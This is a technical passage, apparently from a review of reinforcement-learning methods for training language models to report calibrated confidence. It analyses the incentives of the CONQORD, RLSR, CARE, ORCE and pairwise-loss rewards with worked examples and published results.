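CONQORD adds the quality score as a separate term to prevent this, but the ordering term also contains the quality score. Collecting everything in the full reward that multiplies *Rᵢ* gives a weight of

1 + αΣ*ⱼ*≠*ᵢ* (*cᵢ* − *cⱼ*) = 1 + α*n*(*cᵢ* − *c̄*),

where *c̄* is the average confidence in the batch. The training batches had 32 samples. If the sum runs over all of them, the weight at α = 0.4 is 1 + 12.8(*cᵢ* − *c̄*), which is negative for any response whose confidence is more than about 0.08 below the average. When the average is 0.7, a response with a confidence of 0.4 has a weight of −2.84, so improving its quality by one point lowers its reward by 2.84 points. Shared credit doubles the ordering term, and the weight turns negative at half the distance from the average.

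Lowering α, using a smaller batch, or averaging the comparisons instead of summing them shrinks the effect. With averaging and α = 0.4, the weight cannot fall below 0.6. Fixing the answer and training only the confidence, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did, is a more thorough remedy. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) later did the same in *ORCE* with an order-based method.

### Results on four models

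Tao and colleagues trained four models from 2023 and tested them on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and on 500 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google searches. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched a reference. The table compares each model before and after training. The correlation is between confidence and correctness. A value of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

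| Test set and model | ECE before | ECE after | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, LLAMA-2 7B | 0.633 | 0.186 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| TruthfulQA, Zephyr 7B | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 42.1% | 37.0% |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B | 0.338 | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 32.4% | 32.9% |
| TruthfulQA, LLAMA-2 13B | 0.589 | 0.494 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 30.5% | 30.1% |
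| NQ, LLAMA-2 7B | 0.459 | 0.227 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| NQ, Zephyr 7B | 0.359 | 0.237 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| NQ, Mistral 7B | 0.226 | 0.028 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| NQ, LLAMA-2 13B | 0.389 | 0.292 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 50.4% | 49.8% |

ECE fell in all eight comparisons, but by very different amounts. The correlation, which is much closer to what the reward encourages, rose every time but mostly stayed low. A prompting method that had the model reason step by step and combined several samples did better than CONQORD in some cases, without any training. With this method, LLAMA-2 7B had a correlation of 0.30 on NQ, and LLAMA-2 13B had an ECE of 0.370 on TruthfulQA.

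The side effect on answers did little visible harm to accuracy. Zephyr lost five percentage points on TruthfulQA, but with this many questions, one drop of that size in eight comparisons could be chance. Accuracy hardly changed when Tao and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1.

The CONQORD paper also tests a use that only requires confidence to rank answers well. The trained model looked up documents only when its confidence was at or below a threshold, 0.8 on TruthfulQA and 0.7 on NQ. Retrieval raised accuracy considerably on these low-confidence questions but lowered it on the high-confidence questions in TruthfulQA. A developer who chooses the threshold by trying several values doesn't need the confidence scores to be probabilities.

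### Why calibration error fell anyway

A reward that is maximized by reporting 0 or 1 seems unlikely to improve calibration. The explanations below are interpretations, since Tao and colleagues did not test them separately.

The models started out so overconfident that almost any change to their confidence scores would have lowered ECE. Before training, LLAMA-2 7B was right on 24% of TruthfulQA and had an ECE of 0.633. Giving every answer a confidence of 0 would have lowered its ECE to 0.24, not far above the 0.186 it reached with CONQORD. Even assigning 1 to a random half of the answers and 0 to the rest would have given an ECE of about 0.5. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that methods that lower a model's confidence uniformly across questions similarly improve ECE but leave AUC poor. In the training runs shown in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence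 Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, standard reinforcement learning improved ECE but lowered AUC.

Initial overconfidence cannot explain Mistral's ECE of 0.023. If a model writes only 0 and 1, its ECE is the share of answers on which its stated confidence and the outcome disagree. An ECE of 0.023 would then require almost perfect knowledge of which answers were right, with a correlation of about 0.95 between confidence and correctness. Mistral's correlation was 0.15, so it must have written many intermediate values, and its average confidence must have been close to its accuracy of 33%. The order-preserving reward favours neither intermediate values nor an average that matches accuracy, so training had evidently stopped far from the reward's optimum, at a point where the average happened to be about right.

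CONQORD also penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model, which could keep the stated confidences from reaching the extremes. The penalty is 0.005 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. With this penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times *e* raised to the reward divided by 0.005. Suppose the quality score is correctness and an answer's chance of being right is only 0.05 above average. If the reward sums the comparisons over 32 rollouts, stating 1 instead of 0.9 earns 0.064 more. This multiplies the odds of writing 1 rather than 0.9 by about 360,000, so the penalty would barely restrain a fully trained policy. If the reward averages the comparisons, the factor is only about 1.5, and the penalty could matter a great deal.

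Limited training is a likelier explanation if the comparisons are summed. Tao and colleagues used a small learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a single update for each mini-batch. Confidence values that the policy rarely samples would also spread slowly, as with the Brier reward. An initial round of supervised training can help. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, it roughly doubled the number of different confidence values sampled per question.

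Much of the fall in ECE may not have come from the order-preserving reward. Tao and colleagues plotted ECE for values of α from 0 to 1, on an axis that runs only from about 0.16 to 0.24. Even at α = 0, where the ordering term is switched off, ECE therefore seems to have been far below the 0.633 and 0.459 that LLAMA-2 7B had on the two question sets before training. ECE fell further as α rose, but apparently by less than 0.1. The low ECE at α = 0 is surprising. Leng and colleagues, as summarized by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, found that ordinary preference-trained reward models favour responses with high stated confidence, so a quality reward of that kind should have made the overconfidence worse.

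## Rewards that use only the ranking of confidences

CONQORD's reward depends on how far apart two confidences are, but other rewards use only which one is higher. Some users need no more than this ranking. For example, an editor who sends the least certain fifth of answers to a human reviewer only needs to know which answers those are.

A reward that uses only the ranking of confidences cannot distinguish between policies that rank answers in the same order. Suppose one policy writes 0.9 for checked answers and 0.5 for unchecked ones, and another writes 0.99 and 0.98. Both receive the same reward because the order is the same. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* states more generally that any strictly increasing transformation of an optimal ranking score is also optimal. Honest probabilities can therefore be among the best reports but never the only ones, and Byrne concludes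 that a ranking score can never be strictly proper for probabilities. He also sees an advantage, because the numbers being ranked need not be probabilities. The drawback is that the score does not measure calibration. A ranking reward can at most elicit the true order, and some ranking rewards fail to do so.

### Counting pairs and averaging them

The simplest ranking score is the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney count. It takes every pair of one right and one wrong answer and gives a point if the right answer has the higher confidence, or half a point for a tie. Suppose two answers next to each other in the ranking have chances *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* of being right. Ranking *i* higher earns the point if only *i* is right, and ranking *j* higher earns it if only *j* is right. The probabilities of these two cases differ by *pᵢ* − *pⱼ*, because the case where both are right counts equally towards *pᵢ* and *pⱼ*.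 The more probable answer should therefore go first, even if the two outcomes are related. Byrne proves that the expected count is highest exactly when the ranking matches the order of the answers' true probabilities of being right, with equally probable answers in any order.

The AUC divides this count by the number of right-wrong pairs, and the division can spoil the result. Byrne gives an example with four answers, whose chances of being right are 0.5, 0.5, 0.44 and 0.06. Only three combinations of outcomes are possible:

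| Which answers are right | Probability | Right-wrong pairs | AUC with 1 and 2 tied first, then 3, then 4 | AUC with 3 first, then 1 and 2 tied, then 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only 3 | 7/16 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only 4 | 1/16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 31/48 | 33/48 |

The true order has the lower expected AUC. Each pair counts for a quarter of a point when two answers are right but a third of a point when only one is, so the AUC gives extra weight to the cases where answer 3 succeeds. The plain count weights all pairs equally and gives the true order the higher score, 2.44 points to 2.31.

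Byrne proves that the AUC does elicit the true order if either the number of right answers is fixed in advance or the outcomes are independent. As an example of the first condition, he cites a Kaggle contest in which competitors predicted which of 8,960 possible links in a social network existed, knowing that exactly half did.

A less contrived example shows what happens without them. A forecaster has two equally plausible models of 100 outcomes, ten of which share a feature. Under the first model, the ten have a 40% chance and the rest 50%. Under the second, the ten have a 95% chance and the rest 90%. Averaged over both models, the ten have a 67.5% chance and the rest 70%, yet ranking the ten first gives a higher expected AUC (0.504) than ranking them last (0.496). This happens because the second model produces fewer failures, and so fewer pairs of a success and a failure, which gives each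 of its pairs more weight in the expected AUC.

Training batches do not fully satisfy the independence condition, because rollouts that give the same answer to the same question are all right or all wrong. But Byrne notes that both of his examples involve quite extreme dependence, and with dozens of questions in a batch the share of right answers should not vary enough to matter much.

### How RLSR turns ranks into rewards

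*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* trains models with a ranking reward called Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR). In selective prediction, a model answers only the questions it is likely to get right and leaves the rest to a person. The reward comes from the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

With four answers, the AURC averages the error rates among the top one, the top two, the top three and all four. A mistake in first place counts in all four rates and adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 to their sum. Mistakes in second and third place add 1.08 and 0.58, and a mistake in last place, which counts only in the final rate, adds 0.25. In general, a mistake in place *k* of *N* adds a weight of 1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*N*, and the AURC is the total of these weights divided by *N*.

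In RLSR, the reward is a rollout's weight if its answer is right and minus that weight if it is wrong. The researchers rank all 1,536 rollouts in a batch together by confidence, with 32 rollouts for each of 48 questions. The top rollout has a weight of about 7.9 and the middle one about 0.7, so a wrong answer is penalized far more at the top of the ranking than in the middle.

### Individual credit pays for exaggeration

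An answer with probability *p* of being right and weight *w* has an expected reward of *w*(2*p* − 1). The expected batch total is highest when answers with larger *p* get larger weights, so sharing credit across the batch rewards ranking answers by their true probability of being right.

Individual credit does not reward putting answers in their true order. If *p* is above one half, 2*p* − 1 is positive, so a rollout's own reward rises with its weight and is highest at the top of the ranking. If *p* is below one half, the reward is highest at the bottom. The table shows four answers in their true order, then with the 0.6 answer moved to the top.

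| Chance of being right | Expected reward in the true order | Expected reward after the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.67 | 0.87 | −0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.42 | +0.30 |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Batch total | 2.07 | 1.37 | −0.70 |

Overstating the confidence of the 0.6 answer raises its reward by 0.30, while the two answers it pushes down lose a total of 1.00. RLSR uses individual credit. Its published algorithm computes each rollout's reward and subtracts the group mean. This subtraction does not penalize a rollout for lowering the rewards of others. If anything, a rollout's credit rises slightly when others in its group lose reward, because the mean falls.

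This incentive eventually leads the model to report 1 for the first three answers and 0 for the fourth. If tied answers share their weights equally, the batch total is then 1.60, and changing only one answer's report cannot increase that answer's reward. Like the reward of plus or minus *c* points, RLSR with individual credit has a cut-off at one half and removes all distinctions between probabilities on the same side of it. It also fails Tan and colleagues' condition for proper rewards, because its rewards for right and wrong answers always change at the same rate.

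With individual credit, the position of the cut-off depends on whether right answers earn a reward. The plain AURC penalizes wrong answers and gives right ones nothing, so a rollout can only lose by ranking high, and every answer that might be wrong does best at the bottom. When the whole batch shares the credit, the plain AURC favours the same order as RLSR's signed version, because the weights always add up to *N*. The researchers added the signs because the plain version gives right answers no learning signal. In a small trial on 6,000 HotpotQA questions, the signed version separated the confidences of right and wrong answers more widely.

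The pair count can avoid the conflict between the two kinds of credit if both members of a pair receive the point when the right one ranks higher. Moving past another answer then changes a rollout's own expected reward by *pᵢ* − *pⱼ*, which is also the change in the expected count. For the 0.6 answer, moving to the top changes it by (0.6 − 0.9) + (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.40, so exaggerating confidence no longer raises the rollout's expected reward.

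The count has a different weakness, because it also gives points to wrong answers that rank low. If 70% of the other answers in a batch are right, an answer that is sure to be wrong and ranked last earns a point for each right answer, while one that is sure to be right and ranked first earns points only for the 30% that are wrong. The model would therefore do better to answer wrongly on purpose, unless the reward includes a bonus for correctness or the answer is fixed. RLSR avoids this problem because a right answer earns more than a wrong one at any given rank, although the difference is tiny at the very bottom.

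### RLSR against RLCR

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs and on Big-Math, using the right-or-wrong reward, RLCR and RLSR. In the table, "familiar tasks" are test sets similar to the training data, and "top tenth" means the 10% of answers with the highest confidence.

| Trained on | Reward | AURC, familiar tasks | ECE, familiar tasks | Accuracy of the top tenth, familiar tasks | AURC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
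|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| HotpotQA | RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Big-Math | Right-or-wrong | 0.28 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Big-Math | RLCR | 0.26 | 0.12 | 76.7% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | RLSR | 0.24 | 0.18 | 78.8% | 0.45 | 0.34 |

In all four comparisons, RLSR ranked answers better than RLCR but was worse calibrated. To rule out differences in accuracy, the researchers also compared the models on only the HotpotQA questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. RLSR's mean confidence was 0.89 on the right answers and 0.52 on the wrong ones, while RLCR's was 0.45 and 0.39. RLSR's confidences are still useful for sorting answers, but a reader who took them literally would trust too many wrong ones.

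The size of the advantage is uncertain. When the researchers sampled the HotpotQA models' answers with a little randomness, using five seeds, the gap on familiar tasks was 0.03 (0.478 against 0.509) instead of 0.07. With Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.02. Most of the 0.07 gap came from questions with missing paragraphs, where the AURC was 0.44 with RLSR and 0.55 with RLCR. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, it was 0.44 with RLSR and 0.46 with RLCR.

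RLCR also did unusually badly in this experiment. On the questions with missing paragraphs, the most confident tenth of its answers was 48% right and the most confident half was 47% right, so its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues' own RLCR model had an AUC of 0.80 on questions of this type, with 44% accuracy. If the confidences on right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to an AURC of about 0.32, better than RLSR's. The RLSR researchers trained only a small set of added weights and used the same settings for every reward, and RLCR may have needed different settings.

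A model may also learn to separate answers faster with RLSR because doing so increases its reward more. In the earlier example of twenty attempts, switching from the same number for every answer to a higher number for checked answers than for unchecked ones raises the average RLSR reward from 0.40 to 0.67, but the average RLCR reward only from 0.49 to 0.53.

The trained model had not reached the extreme confidences that individual credit favours. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the HotpotQA-trained RLSR model answered more than half of the questions correctly but wrote a confidence of 1 on only 3% of them. This evidence is indirect because MedQA was not in the training data, but a policy that had learned to write 1 whenever its chance of being right exceeded one half would probably have written it much more often. One pass through the HotpotQA training set is only about 400 updates.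 Longer training with the same reward could therefore worsen the ranking by giving the same confidence to answers that the model now ranks differently.

### Whether selection needs calibration

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* argues that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selecting answers. In the earlier example of twenty attempts, the flat 0.7 was calibrated but useless for selection, while 0.99 on right answers and 0.98 on wrong ones was miscalibrated but separated right from wrong perfectly. Temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses confidences after training without changing their order, doesn't improve selection either. When the researchers applied it to the right-or-wrong model on MedQA, it narrowed the range of confidences from 0–1 to 0.38–0.62 and left the selection of answers unchanged.

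These arguments count against using a low ECE as the goal, but not against RLCR's reward, whose optimum is the honest probability for each answer. Honest probabilities rank answers as well as the model's information allows. Nearly honest ones rank them nearly as well, because two answers can swap places only if their misreports add up to at least the difference between their true probabilities. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) makes this precise by bounding the loss in ranking quality in terms of the loss under a proper score. In theory, then, RLSR could not improve on the ranking of a fully trained RLCR model, so its advantage must come from how training proceeds.

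Calibrated numbers also make it easier to choose a threshold. If confidences are honest, accepting only answers above 0.75 guarantees at least 75% accuracy on average. With only a ranking, someone needs labelled examples to find the cut-off. For MedQA, the researchers searched 1,272 labelled questions for the lowest threshold with at least 75% accuracy, then applied it to 1,273 new ones. With RLSR, 38 answers (3.0%) passed the threshold and 30 of those (78.9%) were correct. With RLCR, 18 (1.4%) passed and 13 of those (72.2%) were correct. These samples are too small to show that either method controls errors better.

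A ranking reward can use any confidence score, and the best results came from measuring confidence as the share of eight sampled answers that agreed. With this measure, the right-or-wrong model had an AURC of 0.37 on the familiar HotpotQA tasks without any confidence training, compared with 0.44 for RLSR's written confidence. RLSR retrained with this measure reached 0.35. Sampling eight answers takes about eight times as much compute as sampling one, which is the main argument for training a model to write a good confidence number in a single answer.

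### A margin between right and wrong answers

Pairwise penalties take a middle course between using only the order and scoring each number separately. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* trains models that answer questions about images. For each pair of one right and one wrong rollout for the same question, it applies the penalty

max(0, 0.05 − (confidence of the right rollout − confidence of the wrong one)).

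The penalty is zero when the correct rollout is at least 0.05 more confident than the incorrect one. It applies to both rollouts in the pair, so individual and shared credit favour the same reports.

If a checked answer has a 90% chance of being right and an unchecked one has a 50% chance, then only the checked answer is right with probability 0.45, and only the unchecked one with probability 0.05. The average penalty is 0.025 if both get the same confidence, 0.005 if the checked answer's confidence is higher by 0.05, and 0.0225 if it is higher by the honest gap of 0.4. The honest gap is therefore penalized almost as much as no gap. Widening the gap up to the 0.05 margin reduces the penalty in the more common case, where only the checked answer is right. Beyond the margin, that case has no penalty left to remove, and a wider gap only increases the penalty when the unchecked answer alone is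 right. The best gap is 0.05, whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.6 and 0.55.

With three answers, the penalty can fail to elicit even the correct order. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, point out that three scores cannot all be one margin apart, because the gap between the highest and lowest is the sum of the other two gaps. They prove that minimizing a margin loss can therefore miss the best AUC. For example, if three independent answers have chances of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.4 of being correct, the average penalty is lowest when the first two get the same confidence and the third gets a confidence 0.05 lower. Squaring the penalty removes the sharp corner at the margin, and Gao and Zhou prove that this restores the true order when the scores can take any value.

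*Ranking-Aware Calibration* argues for comparing confidences with one another because a right-or-wrong label is not itself a calibrated probability, so training should not pull confidence towards 0 or 1. This is a weak objection to strictly proper rewards such as the Brier score, which use the same labels but are still highest on average when the model reports the true probability. The relative penalty, like CONQORD's reward, cannot correct confidence that is too high or too low overall, and a group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong contributes nothing to it.

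The published results match this. With the ranking penalty alone, ECE rose from 0.329 to 0.340 for the smaller Qwen model and from 0.330 to 0.340 for the larger one, while accuracy rose by three percentage points for both. For a third model, InternVL-3.5-8B, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 55.7% and ECE fell from 0.359 to 0.336. The Qwen figures may be unreliable, because accuracy rose by exactly 0.030 and ECE by exactly 0.010 for both models at all three levels of image damage tested, which would be surprising in separate measurements.

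Calibration error was lowest after adding a second penalty, which applies when the model is at least as confident about a damaged image as about the clean original. With both penalties, ECE was 0.28 to 0.31 across all three models, which is still far from calibrated.

### The logistic loss and its missing constant

A different pairwise penalty recovers almost everything. Convert each confidence to its log-odds, *s* = log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), which is 0 at a confidence of 0.5 and 2.2 at 0.9. For each right-wrong pair, the logistic loss is

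log(1 + *e*^−(*s* of the right answer − *s* of the wrong one)).

Unlike the margin loss, it never reaches zero, and it keeps rewarding a wider gap by smaller and smaller amounts. For two answers with chances *pᵢ* and *pⱼ*, write *A* = *pᵢ*(1 − *pⱼ*) for the probability that only *i* is right and *B* = *pⱼ*(1 − *pᵢ*) for the probability that only *j* is. If the gap is *d* = *sᵢ* − *sⱼ*, the expected loss is

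*A* log(1 + *e*^−*d*) + *B* log(1 + *e*^*d*).

Its slope is zero where *e*^*d* = *A*/*B*, so the best gap is

*d* = log(*A*/*B*) = log(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)) − log(*pⱼ*/(1 − *pⱼ*)).

Under the logistic loss, the best gap between two answers' scores is the difference between their true log-odds. These differences are consistent across any number of answers, so one set of scores can give every pair its best gap. Menon and Williamson (2016), in *Bipartite Ranking*, prove that the optimal scores are the true log-odds plus a constant shared by all answers. They also show that under the ordinary pair count, any strictly increasing relabelling of these scores is also optimal. The logistic loss is more restrictive because it depends on the size of the gaps as well as the order.

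For the checked and unchecked answers, the remaining freedom looks like this. All three rows have the same expected loss.

| Confidence if checked | Confidence if unchecked | Odds | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 and 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 9 and 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.917 | 99 and 11 | 0.95 |

The odds always differ by the correct factor of nine, but the reward does not determine the overall level of confidence. One anchor, such as the overall accuracy, is enough to set it. In this example, 70% of the answers are right, and only the middle row has an average confidence of 0.70. Increasing the constant added to the log-odds raises every confidence, so only one constant can make average confidence equal accuracy. A question with a known probability, such as a fair coin toss, would also work as an anchor.

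Adding a Brier penalty also supplies the anchor. Honest reports are among the optimal reports under the logistic loss and are the only optimal ones under the Brier score, so they are the only optimal ones under the sum, however small the Brier weight. The same addition would not fully fix the margin penalty or RLSR with individual credit, because honest reports are not optimal under either of them.

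If the loss compares only rollouts for the same question, each question has its own constant, and the anchor must set all of them. A Brier term would do this, but matching a batch-wide average would not. Like the Brier score alone, the logistic loss favours answers that are certain to be wrong, so it needs either a large enough bonus for correct answers or training that leaves the answers unchanged.

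### Ranking fixed answers in ORCE

*ORCE* takes the second approach. Li and colleagues fix the answer before training the confidence, as in *Rewarding Doubt*, so that the confidence objective doesn't interfere with accuracy.

The method uses several sampled completions to estimate how likely each response is to be correct. The reward compares confidence with these estimates, and responses with higher estimates should receive higher confidence. The estimates give a more detailed ranking than right-or-wrong labels because they can place one probably correct answer above another. But a small sample often misorders answers with similar chances of being correct. If the estimate is the share of successes in eight attempts, an answer with a true chance of 0.6 will appear more likely to be correct than one with a chance of 0.7 about a quarter of the time.

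Li and colleagues report better calibration and better prediction of failures on reasoning and knowledge tests, with accuracy largely preserved. A ranking objective should improve failure prediction, but it doesn't explain the better calibration, because it would give the same reward if every confidence were too high, as long as the order stayed the same. The estimates are on a probability scale, so a reward that compared their values with the stated confidences, and not just their order, would have tied the confidences to that scale.

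## Rewards set by a threshold computed from the batch

Ranking rewards depend on the order of the whole batch, but many users only need a good cutoff. For example, a company that sends a model's answers to customers without reviewing them wants to send as many as it can while keeping errors below some limit. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Hector Rodriguez and Marcus Rohrbach base a reward on that cutoff and call their method CARE (Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation).

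### From coverage to a reward

CARE targets coverage at risk, the largest share of answers a user can accept by setting a confidence threshold while keeping the error rate among them within a tolerance. C@5 is the coverage at a tolerance of 5%. The tolerance applies to the accepted answers as a group, not to each one. In the earlier example of twenty attempts, the ten checked answers each have a 90% chance of being right and the ten unchecked ones each have a 50% chance. With a tolerance of 20%, a user could accept all the checked answers and three unchecked ones, because 2.5 expected errors among 13 answers is an error rate of 19%.

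A threshold can pick out three of the ten unchecked answers only if their confidences differ. If all ten have the honest confidence of 0.5, the threshold must take all or none of them, and coverage is 50% instead of 65%. Adding random digits to the ten confidences would raise coverage, even though the digits contain no information. Coverage at risk therefore rewards ranking answers well and avoiding ties, whether or not the reported numbers are probabilities.

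CARE computes its reward in four steps:

1. On each graphics processor, the model writes 32 rollouts for each of 12 maths questions, which makes a pool of 384. On HotpotQA, the pool is 512.
2. A program sorts the pool by confidence.
3. For each of seven tolerances between 0 and 25%, the program finds the largest group of top-ranked answers whose error rate is within the tolerance. The lowest confidence in this group is the cut-off τ.
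4. A right answer earns a reward above τ and a penalty below it. A wrong answer earns a penalty above τ and a reward below it.

With *y* = 1 for a right answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward at one tolerance is

(2*y* − 1) · sign(*c* − τ) · |*c* − τ|^*m*,

where the exponent *m* is 2 in the main experiments. The table works through a pool of eight answers.

| Confidence | Answer | Error rate down to this row | Reward at 0% tolerance (τ = 0.90) | Reward at 20% tolerance (τ = 0.60) |
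|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 0% | 0.0025 | 0.1225 |
| 0.90 | right | 0% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 33% | 0.0025 | −0.0625 |
| 0.80 | right | 25% | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | right | 20% | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | right | 17% | −0.09 | 0 |
| 0.40 | wrong | 29% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | wrong | 38% | 0.49 | 0.16 |

Coverage is 25% at zero tolerance and 75% at a tolerance of 20%. The wrong answer at 0.85 receives a small reward at zero tolerance and a penalty at 20%.

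### The best report for a given cut-off

One rollout among hundreds usually moves the cut-off very little, so suppose that τ is fixed. (The approximation is weakest at zero tolerance, where a single confident error can determine the cut-off.) If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

*E*(*c*, *p*) = (2*p* − 1) · sign(*c* − τ) · |*c* − τ|^*m*.

Everything after the first factor rises with *c*, wherever the cut-off is, so the best report is 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if it is below. The tolerance changes where the reward crosses zero but not which report is best. Suppose the cut-off at a 5% tolerance is 0.9. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.018 on average if the model honestly reports 0.6 and 0.002 if it reports 1, so the reward favours placing it among answers that should almost never be wrong. RLSR with individual credit also has its turning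 point at one half.

The turning point is one half because right and wrong answers have equal weight. If wrong answers counted *k* times as much, the first factor would be *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which changes sign at *p* = *k*/(*k* + 1). Moving the turning point to 0.95 would require weighting wrong answers 19 times as heavily as right ones. Maximizing coverage requires a somewhat lower turning point, since very safe answers leave room for riskier ones, but the turning point should still depend on the tolerance. Even with the heavier weight, the best report would be 1 or 0, not the true probability.

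Crediting each report with the whole batch's rewards would give the same result as long as the cut-off stayed fixed. A report that moved the cut-off would also change the rewards of the other rollouts, and individual credit doesn't count those changes.

### What the Brier term changes

The coverage rewards are one part of CARE's objective. A right answer earns 0.5 points and a correct format another 0.5. The Brier term has a weight of 0.1, and the seven coverage rewards share a total weight of 0.1.

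The mixture is easiest to solve with an exponent of 1. Write *W* for the coverage weight and *w* for the Brier weight. Apart from terms that do not depend on *c*, the expected reward is

*W*(2*p* − 1)*c* − *w*(*c* − *p*)².

Its slope is zero at

*c* = *p* + *W*(2*p* − 1)/(2*w*),

or at the nearer end of the scale if this falls outside 0 to 1. With equal weights, the best report is 2*p* − 0.5. An honest 0.6 becomes 0.7, an honest 0.4 becomes 0.3, and every answer above 0.75 gets a confidence of 1. The Brier term restores distinctions in the middle of the scale but not at the top, where a user with a 5% tolerance needs them.

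Squaring the distance, as in the main experiments, makes the cut-offs matter. With equal weights, the best report satisfies

*c* − *p* = (2*p* − 1) × (average distance between *c* and the cut-offs),

again limited to the range from 0 to 1. The expected reward has a single peak, so this report is unique. The table compares the two exponents, using one cut-off for simplicity.

| True probability | Best report, exponent 1 | Best report, exponent 2, τ = 0.6 | Best report, exponent 2, τ = 0.9 |
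|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A high cut-off keeps more values in the upper range distinct, but with τ = 0.9 all answers above about 0.92 still tie at 1. The mixed reward is not proper, but it leads to smaller misreports than the coverage reward alone.

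With these weights, a better answer always earns more. The risk of rewarding a worse answer is greatest at a confidence of 0, where a wrong answer collects the full Brier reward and up to 0.1 points for being far below the cut-off. A right answer with the same confidence still earns at least 0.2 points more because of its correctness bonus. Doubling the coverage weight would remove this advantage when the cut-off is close to 1. Rodriguez and Rohrbach warn that carelessly raising the coverage weight can teach the model to give terrible answers with a confidence of 0.

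### Paying for unusual numbers

Two further rewards, each with a weight of 0.1, encourage varied confidences. For the entropy reward, CARE divides the confidence scale into 100 bins and computes 1 − 100*m*ⱼ, where *m*ⱼ is the share of the pool in the rollout's bin. It then raises any value below −1 to −1 and squares the result, keeping its sign. If 384 rollouts were spread evenly, each bin would hold about four. A rollout alone in its bin earns 0.55, while one in a bin of eight or more earns −1. The uniqueness reward is 1 minus twice the share of the pool within 0.01 of the rollout's confidence.

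Neither reward depends on whether the answer is right, and both can outweigh the Brier term. Moving from a crowded bin to an empty one gains about 0.155 points from the entropy reward alone, while overstating the true probability by 0.3 loses 0.009 points from the Brier term.

Together with the coverage reward, they can still produce a useful order. A crowded bin lowers the reward by the same amount for every answer, but the coverage reward multiplies confidence by 2*p* − 1, so the answers most likely to be right gain the most from being in the top bins. If the order became perfect and the histogram perfectly even, each confidence would be a percentile rank. A confidence of 0.8 would mean that the answer was more likely to be right than 80% of the pool.

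A percentile rank is generally not an honest probability. If the chances of being right in a pool are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, an answer with a 90% chance ranks in the middle and gets 0.5. In a pool spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, an answer with a 20% chance also gets 0.5. Percentile ranks average 0.5 in any pool, so a model with 73% accuracy that reported them would have an ECE of at least 0.23. In the example of twenty attempts, percentile ranks would scatter the checked answers between 0.5 and 1 and the unchecked ones between 0 and 0.5. The average squared gap would be 0.23, compared with 0.17 for honest reports and 0.21 for reporting 0.7 every time.

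### The objection to scoring answers one at a time

Rodriguez and Rohrbach motivate CARE by arguing that rewards such as RLCR push confidence towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which leaves no information about how answers compare. Such rewards do push confidence this way on a single labelled answer, because the Brier reward is highest when the confidence *c* equals the label *y*.

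However, the policy writes its confidence without knowing the label, so training averages the two pushes. At a confidence of 0.7 on the 70% question, right answers push the confidence up with a slope of 0.6 and wrong answers push it down with a slope of 1.4. Weighted by frequency, both pushes are 0.42, so they cancel. At 0.9, the weighted upward push is 0.14 and the downward push is 0.54. The Brier reward therefore still favours 0.7, whereas the coverage reward with a fixed cut-off favours 0 and 1.

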